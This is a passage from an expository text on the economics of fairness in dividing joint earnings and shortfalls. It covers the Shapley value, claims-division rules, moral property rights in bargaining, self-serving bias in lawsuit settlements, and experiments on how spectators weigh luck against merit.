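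The rule has familiar results in simpler cases. If the total is just the sum of what people produce separately, everyone adds the same amount in every order, so the Shapley value matches the libertarian ideal. Like that ideal, it doesn't distinguish between effort and luck. If two people can earn v1 and v2 alone and M together, the first person adds v1 when she joins first and M − v2 when she joins second, and her average is

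(v1 + M − v2)/2.

This is the Nash bargaining solution with the amounts people can earn alone as their disagreement payoffs.

When three people bargain, they may reject a division that follows the Shapley value. Musicians 1 and 2 would get $700 between them, but they could earn $800 by leaving musician 3 out. In game theory, the *core* is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to leave. Here the only such division is $500, $300 and $100, because every pair must receive at least what it could earn as a duo. Musician 3 might therefore have to accept less than the Shapley value to stay in the trio.

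### How impartial people divide joint earnings

De Clippel and Rozen recruited 286 decision makers, mostly students, at Brown University to find out how people with no stake would divide such earnings. In one version, three other participants answered trivia questions to win objects, such as a bicycle wheel, that had value only in combination with other people's objects. The decision makers did not see the questions or the objects, only how much each combination of people could earn. In a second version, the three people received the same objects at random. In both versions, the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision in each session. The third version was hypothetical and used the musicians.

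Each decision maker faced seven problems, including one in which the three people were interchangeable. De Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 decision makers who did not split the money evenly in that problem, which left 274. The table shows how they divided the money in the musicians' problem, with amounts from the first two versions multiplied by ten for comparison.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
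|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Shapley value | $400 | $300 | $200 |
| Core | $500 | $300 | $100 |
| Average, objects won in quiz | $340 | $290 | $269 |
| Average, random objects | $338 | $300 | $262 |
| Average, musicians | $374 | $296 | $231 |

The averages fall between equal shares and the Shapley value. De Clippel and Rozen found the same in the other problems and summarise it as

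share = δ × Shapley value + (1 − δ) × equal share.

When δ = 0, everyone gets an equal share, and when δ = 1, each person gets their own Shapley value. The estimated δ was 0.368 with the quiz, 0.369 with random objects and 0.613 with the musicians. These figures come from the working paper, but the main result of the journal article, de Clippel and Rozen (2022), is also a mix of equal shares and the Shapley value.

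Under the Shapley value, a person who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, but decision makers gave her an average of $11.34 of $60 in the quiz version and $13.00 in the random version. They seem to have thought that just being one of the three entitled her to something.

The formula explains about 98% or more of the variation in the averages, but it doesn't necessarily predict individual decisions as well. If some people always split evenly and others always followed the Shapley value, the averages would still fall between the two. In an early version of the study, based on the quiz data alone, de Clippel and Rozen (2013) found a wide range of opinions, and the range differed from problem to problem. The 2020 paper reports that a mix of the equal split and the Shapley value describes 93% of the quiz version's decision makers better than two rival rules do. That 93% includes people who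 always split evenly, because they fit the formula with no weight on the Shapley value (δ = 0).

### Why the quiz made no difference

The value of δ was almost exactly the same whether people won their objects in a quiz or received them by chance. This is the most surprising result for the study of earned entitlements, because the experiments on earned money would lead us to expect spectators to reward differences more when people had earned them.

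This was not a strong test of earning, though. The decision makers did not know how hard the quiz was or how the answers affected the value of each combination. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that many of them may therefore have treated the values as random in both versions. That would have been nearly right, because the recipients had several chances to win each object and won all the objects available to them in every session. Some recipients were worth more to the group because the experimenters had made more useful objects available to them, not because they had done better in the quiz.

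It's harder to explain why decision makers gave any weight to differences that they knew were random. Konow's spectators almost completely ignored an arbitrary difference in pay, but they knew that both partners had done the same amount of work, which gave them a reason to split evenly. The recipients of random objects had done no work, so only their value to the group distinguished them. The decision makers may have thought that being important to the group justified a larger share even if it was due to luck. They may also have assumed that the experimenters wanted them to use the numbers, since little else differed across the seven problems they saw.

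The higher weight on the Shapley value in the musicians' version also has several possible explanations. Musicians may seem more responsible for their ability to draw a crowd than students do for a basket of random objects. But the decisions in that version were hypothetical, and the sums were ten times as large. De Clippel and Rozen did not vary these features separately, so we can't tell how much the description mattered.

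### What people could earn alone

Nobody in these seven problems could earn anything alone. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) changed this in two online experiments and found that the mix of equal shares and the Shapley value no longer described people's decisions well. Participants in the United States divided 60 pieces of imaginary gold between three video game characters. The two experiments had 75 and 74 participants, respectively, after d'Eon and Larson removed people who had answered too quickly or nonsensically.

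The first experiment compared games that had the same Shapley value for different reasons. In some, the characters differed only in what they could earn alone, and in others only in what they could earn in pairs. Participants divided the gold more unequally when the characters differed in what they could earn alone, so they did not care only about the Shapley value. At least a third of participants split the gold evenly in every game.

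The second experiment included games in which solo earnings were a misleading guide to the Shapley value. In one, character A could earn 10 alone, while B and C could earn nothing. Together, A and B could earn 40, A and C could earn 10, and B and C could earn 20. A earns more than B when each works alone, but B earns more than A when paired with C. These advantages cancel out, so the Shapley value is 25 each for A and B and 10 for C. Most participants nevertheless chose something between an equal split and giving everything to A.

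Participants may have relied on the numbers that were easiest to interpret. It takes some arithmetic to work out how much B adds to different groups, but anyone can see that A earns 10 alone and B earns nothing. Participants may also have thought a character had a stronger claim to gold she could have earned without help. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could show participants each character's average marginal contribution and see whether they still favoured A.

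## Bargaining when the claims exceed the money

When people work on something together, their estimates of their own contributions can add up to more than the whole. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites a 1979 study by Ross and Sicoly in which spouses overestimated their own part in household tasks such as making breakfast, cleaning and caring for children. If Ann thinks she did two thirds of the work and Ben thinks he did half, no division can give both what they think they deserve.

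Claims can also exceed the money when nobody has exaggerated, as when a bankrupt firm owes its suppliers more than it has. This is a *claims problem*, a division in which recognised claims add up to more than there is to share. The suppliers accept each other's invoices and only have to settle who bears the loss. Ann and Ben have a harder task, because they also disagree about the claims.

### Dividing a shortfall

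Suppose one person claims $80 and another claims $40, but there is only $90 to divide. *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims* (Gächter and Riedl, 2006) compares three well-known rules for such cases. The *proportional* rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim. The *constrained equal-awards* rule pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. The *constrained equal-losses* rule subtracts the same amount from every claim, except that nobody's share falls below zero.

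| Rule | Division of $90 | Division of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $60 and $30 | $20 and $10 |
| Constrained equal awards | $50 and $40 | $15 and $15 |
| Constrained equal losses | $65 and $25 | $30 and $0 |

With $90, the proportional rule pays each person three quarters of their claim. Equal awards would be $45 each, but the second person claimed only $40, so the other $5 goes to the first. The claims exceed the money by $30, so under equal losses each person gives up $15. With only $30 to divide, equal losses would be $45 each, which is more than the second person's whole claim, so she gets nothing and the first person gets the $30.

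Gächter and Riedl point out that these are the only three rules that meet a set of reasonable conditions. One condition is that people with equal claims get equal amounts. Another is that the division is the same whether the money shrinks all at once or in stages. Suppose two people with claims of $80 and $40 agree how to divide $90, then learn that only $30 is left. Under each rule, they get the same amounts whether they divide the $30 using their original claims or treat their shares of the $90 as new claims. People still have to decide whether fairness means equal fractions, equal payments or equal sacrifices.

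The rules also differ in how much they reward exaggeration. If the first person could raise her claim from $80 to $120 unchallenged, she would gain $7.50 under the proportional rule, $20 under equal losses, and nothing under equal awards. All three rules assume that somebody has already checked the claims.

Real settlements may not follow any of these division rules exactly. In late 2002 and early 2003, United Airlines negotiated pay cuts with its unions under the threat of bankruptcy. Gächter and Riedl (2003) report in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* that the highly paid pilots gave up 29% of their wages and the flight attendants 9%. The proportional rule would have cut everyone's wages by the same percentage, and equal losses would have taken a larger percentage from the lower-paid. The actual cuts were therefore closer to equal awards than proportional cuts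 would have been, although the unions' relative bargaining power may have mattered as much as ideas of fairness.

### Claims and disagreement payoffs together

None of the three rules accounts for what happens if the parties fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution does, but it leaves out claims. In 1992, the economists Youngsub Chun and William Thomson took both into account, with cases such as wage negotiations in mind. According to a passage quoted in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (Gächter and Riedl, 2002), a claim in such cases may come from how similar disputes ended elsewhere, or from a promise that the firm made in better times and can no longer keep.

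Chun and Thomson's solution can be shown on a graph with one person's payoff on each axis. A straight line runs from the disagreement payoffs, which are what the parties would get without a deal, to the payoffs they claim. The solution is the best feasible point on that line, where the money runs out as both payoffs move towards the claims.

In symbols, let the claims be c1 and c2, the disagreement payoffs d1 and d2, and the sum M. Each person covers the same fraction λ of the distance from her disagreement payoff to her claim:

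x1 = d1 + λ(c1 − d1) and x2 = d2 + λ(c2 − d2).

The two shares have to add up to M, so

λ = (M − d1 − d2)/(c1 + c2 − d1 − d2).

If both people get nothing without a deal, λ is M/(c1 + c2) and the solution is the proportional rule. The table applies the formula to claims of $80 and $40 on $90, with three pairs of disagreement payoffs.

| Disagreement payoffs | Nash solution | Chun and Thomson's solution |
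|---|---|---|
| $0 and $0 | $45 and $45 | $60 and $30 |
| $30 and $0 | $60 and $30 | $63.33 and $26.67 |
| $0 and $30 | $30 and $60 | $53.33 and $36.67 |

Raising someone's disagreement payoff by $30 always gains her $15 under the Nash solution, but under Chun and Thomson's solution it gains the first person $3.33 and the second $6.67. The Nash solution can also give someone more than she claimed, as in the last row, where the second person gets $60. This can't happen under Chun and Thomson's solution as long as nobody's disagreement payoff exceeds her claim. Under their solution, disagreement payoffs also matter less as the shortfall shrinks, because λ approaches one and everyone gets nearly all of her claim.

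The line can also be drawn when the parties bargain over something other than money and one person's loss does not exactly equal the other's gain. It then stops where the feasible outcomes end.

### A claim with no power behind it

The solutions differ most when one person has a much larger claim but both have the same disagreement payoff. Bargaining power then favours an even split, so the larger claim is the only reason for an uneven one. The controller experiments could not separate the effect of the claim from that of bargaining power, because the person with the better claim could also take the money without the other's agreement.

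Gächter and Riedl separated claims from power in an experiment described in 2003 and published in a journal in 2005. They paired 90 first-year students in Vienna and asked each pair to imagine heading two departments of a firm. Everyone had eight minutes to answer 16 general-knowledge questions, and then learned only whether they had done better or worse than their partner. In this scenario, the firm had always divided a salary budget of 2,490 points, worth about €18, by giving the better performer 1,660 and the other 830, and these amounts became the two claims.

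Each person then rolled a die. If the two dice added up to 11 or 12, a one-in-twelve chance, the firm paid the claims in full. Otherwise the budget shrank to 2,050 points, 440 fewer than the claims required, and the two had to negotiate. All but one of the 45 pairs had to do so. The small chance of full payment gave students a reason to take the quiz seriously.

Before negotiating, each student privately wrote down how a neutral arbitrator would divide the 2,050 points fairly. The partners then had 15 minutes to exchange proposals over a computer network. They could make any proposal at any time and attach messages, as long as they did not threaten their partner or reveal who they were. If they failed to agree, each received only a fee for attending.

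Once the budget had shrunk, the claims had no legal force. Winners and losers of the quiz had the same disagreement payoff, time and available moves, so the Nash solution gives the winner half, or 1,025 points. Chun and Thomson's solution gives her two thirds, about 1,367. The equal-awards rule would give her 1,220 and the equal-losses rule 1,440.

In earlier experiments where people bargained in this way without claims, they almost always split the money evenly. Gächter and Riedl found that the claims affected every stage of the negotiation:

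- **Opening offers** reflected what people privately thought was fair as well as their bargaining strategy.
- **Concessions** also depended on these views.
- **Duration** tended to increase when the partners' ideas of a fair division conflicted. Such conflicts help explain why bargainers so often agree only just before a deadline.
- **Agreements** correlated strongly with what the partners had said was fair, and the conflicts also affected whether they agreed at all.

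Suppose the winner thinks she should get 1,400 points and the loser thinks the winner should get 1,200. Both accept that the winner deserves more than half, but they still disagree about 200 points. Each may be slow to concede because she feels the disputed points are already hers.

Gächter and Riedl report that the losers felt strongly obliged to accept a smaller share, which is an obligation in Schlicht's sense. Demiral and Mollerstrom's responders, by contrast, would not accept less from someone who had won a contest. The results may differ because Demiral and Mollerstrom's winners had earned a role, while Gächter and Riedl's had a claim to a definite amount of money.

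Gächter and Riedl call this kind of entitlement a *moral property right*. The holder cannot enforce it, and it gives her nothing if the talks fail, but it influences the negotiation because she defends it and others partly respect it. In their 2002 draft, they give the example of tenants in New York who resisted increases in their low, long-regulated rents, sometimes violently, because they felt entitled to them.

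The experiment shows that claims matter, but it is less clear why. The winner had performed better, which supports a desert claim, and the firm's policy had also promised her 1,660 points, which is closer to a prior right. Every pair had a winner with both kinds of claim, so we cannot tell which kind people respected. Giving the larger claim to the winner of a coin toss would separate the two. The instructions also said that the better performer had "earned a salary claim", and this wording may itself have influenced people, as the wording may have in Hoffman and Spitzer's 1985 experiment.

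Setting the task in a firm may have suggested to participants how to behave, since most people expect better workers to earn more. Gächter and Riedl added the firm because students in a pilot found the task too artificial without a setting. The correlation between private views and agreements is also hard to interpret. Someone who is generally demanding may both name a high figure as fair and bargain hard for it. Writing down a fair division just before negotiating may also have made people more reluctant to depart from it.

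### Neutral judgements and actual agreements

In a 2006 study, Gächter and Riedl compared what uninvolved people thought was fair with what bargainers agreed to. They asked 59 students to read about a budget that had shrunk from 2,490 to 2,050 and say what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Another 80 students took a quiz and bargained over the same amounts for real money. Some pairs had claims of 1,640 and 850, and others had much more unequal claims of 1,980 and 510.

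| Better performer's share of 2,050 | Claims of 1,640 and 850 | Claims of 1,980 and 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Proportional | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Equal awards | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Average neutral judgement | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| Average agreement | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| Pairs that agreed | 9 of 12 | 22 of 28 |

The neutral students mostly favoured something close to proportional division. When Gächter and Riedl described the rules to another group and asked for a ranking, 46 of 60 people put the proportional rule first. The bargainers agreed on splits much closer to even. Claims did affect them, since every agreement in a comparison group without a quiz or claims was an even split. But the claims moved agreements only about half of the way from an even split to the average neutral judgement when they were 1,640 and 850, and about a third of the way when they were 1,980 and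 510.

Making the claims more unequal raised the average neutral judgement by 10 percentage points but the average agreement by only one. With just 31 agreements, the true change in agreements could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of nearly 8, which is still less than the change in judgements. Agreements were also twice as spread out when the claims were more unequal. Nine of the 22 pairs with those claims split the money exactly evenly, while others came much closer to the claims.

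When the claims were 1,980 and 510 points, the losers who reached a deal got about 850 points on average. They would have received 510 if the budget had not shrunk. The cut left them better off because it replaced a fixed payment with a negotiation in which they could refuse. None of the three rules allows this outcome, because each limits people to at most their claim.

Gächter and Riedl conclude that equal awards predicts the agreements best, but the evidence for this is thin for the more unequal claims. They ranked three rules and an even split by how close each came to each agreement. An even split came closest for 15 of the 22 pairs and equal awards for five. Equal awards had a slightly better average rank (1.8 against 1.9) because it came second for most of the other pairs, while an even split came last for six. The pairs seem to have divided into a larger group whose agreements were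 near half and a smaller group whose agreements were near the claims, and an average doesn't describe either group very well.

Their explanation is that negotiators look for an obvious point on which to agree. One such point is a division in proportion to the claims, and another is an even division, since the disagreement payoffs are equal. The further apart the two points are, the more the compromises will vary.

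Bargainers may have departed from neutral opinion partly because the two groups had different kinds of performance in mind, and not only because the bargainers had a stake. The neutral students read about better "performance" in general and may have pictured a manager who had done much more for the firm. The bargainers knew that the performance was a 12-minute quiz, which the winner might have won by a single answer. Gächter and Riedl argue that Konow's accountability principle supports the proportional rule here, but under that principle a narrow win in a quiz hardly justifies a claim nearly four times as large. A better comparison would have neutral people divide money between students who had taken the same quiz.

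Nine of the 40 pairs failed to agree and got nothing, though both people might have done better by accepting almost any offer. The reasons people refuse are easier to see in experiments where the claims themselves are open to argument.

### How a stake changes what seems fair

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked for seven hours and another for ten. The seven-hour worker received $25, and participants said how much the ten-hour worker should get. They suggested $35.24 on average when they had done the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when someone else had.

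Pay proportional to hours would be $35.71. People who had worked longer asked for almost exactly that amount, while people who had worked less went only about halfway from equal total pay to proportional pay. This kind of *self-serving bias* is hard to notice in oneself because each person can defend the figure that favors her with a sound principle.

George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues studied how this bias affects negotiation by having students try to settle a lawsuit. In the version published in 1993, which McAdams reviews, one student in each pair played the plaintiff in a real accident case and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and had half an hour to agree on a payment. The defendant started with $10 and paid the plaintiff $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff received the $30,560 a judge had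 awarded, converted at the same rate, and both paid legal costs. Neither student knew the judge's figure while negotiating.

Before negotiating, each student privately estimated the judge's award and a fair settlement. On average, the plaintiffs' estimates were $14,527 higher than the defendants' for the award and $17,709 higher for the fair settlement. The students knew that both sides had the same information.

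A simple model shows how such a gap can prevent a deal. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of P, the defendant expects D, and a trial costs each of them k. The plaintiff will accept any settlement above P − k, and the defendant will pay anything up to D + k. They can settle only if

P − k ≤ D + k, or P − D ≤ 2k.

With a gap of $14,527, each side's legal costs would have to be at least about $7,260 for them to settle. If the costs are lower, both sides prefer to go to court, and at least one will be disappointed.

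According to this model, higher legal costs should lead to more settlements, but Loewenstein and colleagues found no significant effect of costs. The gap between what the two sides considered fair also predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between the awards they expected. McAdams suggests that the students judged fairness only by the merits of the case. If so, they may have turned down settlements that seemed unfair even when a trial was likely to leave them worse off.

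The correlation could have another cause. Stubborn people, for example, might make extreme estimates and also refuse to settle. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment in 1995 that varied only when students learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who learned it before reading the testimony, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned it afterwards. In the second group, the two sides no longer differed in their estimates of the award or of a fair settlement. Both groups negotiated with the same facts and incentives, so this is strong evidence that people become biased while they take in the information, by giving more weight to whatever helps their side. Giving both sides more information could therefore push them further apart.

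*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes a simpler dispute, in which people bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Again, each side's idea of a fair outcome favoured itself. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which suggests that experienced negotiators have this bias too.

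### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The parties to many disputes know their side from the start, so they cannot copy the 1995 experiment. Babcock and colleagues tested a more practical method in 1997 with 98 business students and the same lawsuit. The two sides made sealed offers every five minutes, and each round without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees on the scale of the case. The results counted towards the students' grades. After reading the testimony, half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

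| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average rounds to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap in predicted award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The students earned money or extra points for predicting the award accurately, so they had a reason to avoid biased predictions. The gap averaged $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among the ten pairs who did not.

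Part of the effect may have come from the instructions. Before being asked for the list, plaintiffs were told that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants were told that judges often award more than defendants expect. Students who believed this would have moved their predictions closer together without thinking about any weaknesses. However, Babcock and colleagues report that in their earlier research, telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. People expected their opponents to be biased but didn't think they were biased themselves. This makes it more likely that writing the list mattered, though an experiment that gave one group only the warning would settle the question.

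Unlike many negotiations, the lawsuit also had a correct answer, which was the judge's award. Two people with undisputed claims of $80 and $40 can still disagree about how to divide $90. The first may prefer equal losses, which gives her $65, and the second may prefer equal awards, which gives her $40. Neither has misread any evidence, so listing weaknesses may not bring them together. It could still help each see that the other is also relying on a principle.

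### Bargaining over a joint product

When people produce the money together, they can base their claims on what each contributed. Emin Karagözoğlu and Arno Riedl had pairs earn a joint sum by doing a task and then negotiate over it. Participants expected the division to reflect each person's contribution and thought a proportional division was fair, and their agreements reflected these views. Unlike impartial spectators, these negotiators had their own money at stake and could block any division they disliked.

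People can divide a sum in proportion to contributions only if they know what the contributions were. Gächter and Riedl's students knew who had won the quiz but not by how much, so the firm's old salaries were the only figures they had to argue from. A past division can gain authority this way even if it matched the contributions poorly from the start. Detailed information about performance would give people a reason to question that division, but also more to interpret in their own favour, as the plaintiffs and defendants did with the testimony.

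Claims may count for less if one side can commit itself to a demand. In the Vienna experiments, either person could change her proposal until time ran out. If one of them could make her last demand impossible to withdraw, the negotiation would become an ultimatum game. The other person could then defend even a very good claim only by refusing the demand and getting nothing.

When three people must all agree, one of them can block a deal that the other two accept. In a 2016 study by Anita Gantner and colleagues, three people produced a sum together and then divided it under one of three procedures, each of which required everyone's consent. The participants again thought that people who contributed more should get more, but they rewarded contributions less than a strictly proportional rule would. De Clippel and Rozen's impartial decision makers also tended towards equal shares, although nobody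 could reject their divisions. The need to win everyone's consent therefore can't be the only reason that divisions among three people tend towards equal shares.

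## Luck, unequal chances and what counts as earned

Two bargainers can agree that whoever contributed more should get more, and still argue about how one of them came to contribute more. Ben may admit that Ann produced three quarters of the goods but point out that she got the faster machine by luck, or that he would have worked as long as she did if he had been offered the same pay. Whether such arguments persuade people depends on what they count as earning a larger share. Economists have studied this mainly with impartial spectators.

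### Performance or a lottery

In the standard experiment, two workers do the same job online and one of them gets all the pay, either because he performed better or because he won a lottery. A spectator who knows the reason may then move some of the money to the other worker. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, ran this experiment with 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Each spectator decided how to split $6 between two real workers. The workers never learned who had started with the money, so spectators did not have to worry about disappointing a winner.

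| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Average given to the loser of a lottery | $1.91 | $2.50 |
| Average given to the weaker performer | $1.33 | $2.03 |
| Split evenly after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split evenly after a difference in performance | 15.3% | 35.6% |

The dollar averages are converted from an index of inequality that runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when one worker keeps everything. The index rose by 0.195 in the United States and 0.155 in Norway when performance replaced the lottery, and chance alone would almost never produce increases that large. In a third condition, a lottery again decided who got the money, but redistribution took two dollars from the winner for every dollar it gave the loser. Even so, 58% of Americans and 76% of Norwegians split the money evenly.

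Almås and colleagues also estimated how many people hold each fairness ideal. Meritocrats, who accept unequal pay for performance but not for luck, made up 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians, which is not a significant difference. The countries differed in their shares of libertarians and egalitarians. Libertarians, who in this experiment leave even a lottery winner with the whole $6, made up 29% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians, while egalitarians made up 15% and 36%. Each spectator saw only one condition, so these shares describe populations and can't be used to classify individuals. They imply that fewer than half of the people in either country would divide the money differently depending on whether the inequality came from luck or performance.

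Some people reward luck, but less than they reward performance. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with MBA students, who left lottery winners further ahead than the American sample above did (an index of 0.43, compared with 0.36). About half of the students fitted none of the three ideals. The largest identifiable group among them, 19.5% of all the students, gave lottery losers more than they gave weaker performers, but still gave lottery winners the larger share.

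### Luck that follows from a choice

The plainest kind of luck is a lottery that the experimenter imposes, but people also choose risks. Suppose Ann and Ben can each take $4 for sure or toss a coin for $10 or nothing. If both toss and only Ann wins, one might call the result fair because they had the same chance, or think she should share because only luck gave her more. If Ben takes the $4 and Ann tosses and wins, he has less partly because he chose the safe option.

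Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), in *Just Luck*, studied divisions after choices of this kind. Many participants considered only the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution once the results were known. Many also distinguished inequality caused by different choices from inequality caused by luck alone. These findings held for both spectators and people dividing their own money, so they may carry over to bargaining more easily than results from spectators alone. They suggest that "you were only lucky" is a weaker objection from someone who declined the same gamble.

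### When a little performance is enough

Most real advantages combine luck and performance. *The Merit Primacy Effect* (Cappelen, Moene and colleagues, 2023) varied the proportions of the two. The details here are from the 2017 working paper, which covers 1,005 American spectators. Two workers spent ten minutes on tasks worth $6 in total. In one condition, a lottery decided who got $5.40 for nine minutes of work, and performance decided who got 60 cents for the other minute. Another condition reversed these amounts. In the remaining two, luck alone or performance alone decided who got the $6.

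| Part of the $6 that depended on performance | Spectators who split evenly | Spectators who moved nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 10% |
| 10% | 22% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% | 27% |
| All | 28% | 23% |

The fall from 68% to 22% overstates the change in attitudes. A spectator who shared the lottery money equally and let the better performer keep his 60 cents would leave the workers with $3.30 and $2.70, which is not an even split but is close to one. Cappelen and colleagues therefore compared the average amounts with a benchmark. If spectators give the winner L when only luck matters and P when only performance matters, and luck decided a fraction f of the money, the benchmark is

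f × L + (1 − f) × P.

Spectators gave the winner almost 20% more than this benchmark when performance decided 10% of the money, and 11% more when it decided 90%. The winner received nearly as much when performance decided 10% of the money as when it decided all of it.

Spectators were also significantly more generous to the winner when performance decided 90% of the money than when it decided all of it. It is hard to think of a principle by which adding some luck should increase the winner's share. This may be because the analysis covers only pairs in which the same worker won both the lottery and the task, so spectators in the mixed conditions saw someone who had won twice.

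### Effort that circumstances shaped

In these experiments the lottery had no influence on how anyone worked. Outside the laboratory, people with better prospects usually have more reason to try hard, so good luck can lead to greater effort. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2025) tests whether spectators take this into account, and the full results are in a working paper from October 2023.

He hired online workers to collect email addresses and let them decide how many to collect. A lottery set each worker's pay at either 50 cents or 10 cents per task. He then formed pairs in which one worker, A, had the high rate and the other, B, had the low rate. In the control condition, both workers chose how much to do before they learned their rates. In the treatment condition, they knew their rates from the start, and workers completed an average of 16.8 tasks at the high rate and 5.0 at the low rate.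 B's bad luck reduced his pay per task in both conditions, but it also discouraged him from working only in the treatment condition.

A sample of 653 American adults, the spectators, divided the earnings of such pairs. Each considered seven hypothetical scenarios, ranging from A doing all 50 tasks to B doing all 50, and an eighth showing what the two workers had really done. Spectators did not know which scenario was real, and Andre carried out the decisions of 100 spectators. The hypothetical scenarios were the same in both conditions, so a spectator who wanted to make up for the discouragement should have given B more in the treatment condition.

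Without any redistribution, B would have received 31.9% of the money on average. Spectators gave him 44.1% in the control condition and 43.6% in the treatment condition. The 95% range for the treatment's effect on B's share runs from a loss of 1.8 percentage points to a gain of 0.8. When Andre pooled this experiment with two variations, for a total of 2,409 spectators, he estimated a difference of 0.0 points, with a range of 0.7 in either direction.

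In the scenario where A completed 35 tasks and B 15, B would have completed about 50 at A's rate of pay if he responded to pay as the average worker did. Someone who wanted to reward both workers for what they would do under equal conditions would therefore give B more than half. Spectators gave him 26% in the control condition and about the same in the treatment condition.

Konow's spectators ignored an arbitrary difference in pay. Andre's spectators similarly undid most of the lottery's effect on what each task was worth, but they did not correct for its effect on how many tasks workers completed. This limits the predictions we can draw from the accountability principle, which ties shares to what people can control. People seem to treat effort as something a worker controls even when they know what caused it.

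### Why spectators did not correct for it

Andre found no sign that spectators underestimated how much circumstances influence behaviour, as psychologists have long suspected people do. When he offered them a reward for accuracy, they estimated that the high pay rate multiplied workers' output by 3.46, and the true figure was 3.33. They had not simply overlooked this effect when deciding, either. Another 274 spectators gave B 43.5% after Andre told them, just before they decided, that pay strongly affected how much people worked and showed them workers' own comments explaining why.

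But a spectator who knows how workers respond on average still doesn't know what this particular B would have done. Andre removed that uncertainty in an experiment with 945 new spectators. He had new workers commit in advance to a number of tasks for each rate, then drew a rate and held them to their commitment. This let him tell some spectators that B would have done no more work at the high rate, and others that B would have done as much as A. He didn't tell a third group what B would have done.

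Spectators gave B 9.7 percentage points more when they knew he would have matched A than when they knew he would have done no extra work, nearly doubling his share. Spectators who didn't know what he would have done treated him much like a worker known to be unwilling. Andre calls this a "burden of the doubt". A disadvantaged worker can rarely prove what he would have done with better chances, so people judge him by what he did.

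Even with proof of what people would have done in the same circumstances, only a minority wanted to reward it. Andre estimates that 28% of Americans want to reward this hypothetical work, while 40% want to reward the work people actually did, whatever the reason for it. One participant in a follow-up wrote, "I went with what was. Not what could've been." Another 16% accept the original pay, and 15% always prefer an even split.

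The 40% may not be making a mistake, since in the example above A did complete 35 tasks, while B spent the time he saved on something else. But if spectators were mainly compensating A for unpleasant work, they should have rewarded actual effort more when workers found the task tedious than when they enjoyed it. Andre varied whether the task was tedious or enjoyable with 802 people and found no such difference.

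### When circumstances do count

Spectators' views also depended on how the unequal pay rates came about. With another 1,192 participants, who knew what the disadvantaged worker would have done, Andre compared rates set by a fair draw with rates set by an unfair process, such as one worker selfishly taking the high rate. More people compensated the disadvantaged worker when the process was unfair. More also did so when they had an unexpected $20 bonus to distribute, which let them help that worker without taking money the other had already earned.

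Andre then asked 1,222 people to redistribute income in more realistic hypothetical cases. In one, a white employee works hard and wins a promotion with a $10,000 bonus, while a black employee with the same racist boss, who has never promoted anyone of colour, doesn't try. Respondents gave the black employee 14% of the bonus on average, though most gave him nothing. When they read that he would have worked just as hard under a fair boss, his average share rose to 28%.

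The same kind of information had much less effect in the other cases. It added 4 percentage points for someone who had grown up poor and never worked hard, and 3 for a software developer who couldn't afford the risk of founding a company. Perhaps people blamed the racist boss for a specific wrong but saw poverty and a lack of inherited money as ordinary bad luck, though the cases differ in too many ways to be sure. In a separate survey, 81% of respondents thought the employees' circumstances were unfair, yet 96% considered it fair that their different choices led to different outcomes.

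### Who honours an earned claim

People judging a claim also differ in how much weight they give to earning. In 2011 Abigail Barr, Justine Burns and colleagues reported experiments in Oxford and Cape Town in which participants divided money among groups of four. In both cities, better-off participants based other people's shares more on their starting sums when those sums had been earned than when they had been assigned by chance. Poorer participants did not make this distinction.

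This could mean that being poor weakens people's respect for earned claims, or that people who care about earning tend to become better off. Barr, Luis Miller and Paloma Úbeda later helped to separate these explanations by testing the same people in Spain twice, a year apart. Those who lost their jobs between the tests came to respect earned claims less.

Schooling seems to have the opposite effect. Pamela Jakiela, Edward Miguel and Vera te Velde (2015) combined a laboratory experiment with data from a randomised scholarship programme for girls in Kenya. They found that higher academic achievement made young women less willing to take money that others had earned by working, and moved them towards even splits in the dictator game. Because the programme's locations were chosen at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of more and less educated people.

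The link with education may not hold everywhere. In the experiment by Almås and colleagues, replacing luck with performance raised the inequality index by 0.245 among Americans with a degree but only 0.120 among those without one. In Norway the increases were 0.146 and 0.171, respectively. Barr and Miller (2019), in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, regard this contrast as potentially very important. But the American difference is only just significant (p = 0.047), and it is no longer significant once Almås and colleagues adjust for multiple comparisons.

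### Attacking a claim as luck

A bargainer who faces a strong claim can try to show that the advantage behind it came from luck. Nobody in these experiments had to persuade an opponent, so applying their results to bargaining is an inference. An opponent with money at stake will probably be harder to persuade than a spectator, because having a stake strongly biased the students who negotiated over the lawsuit.

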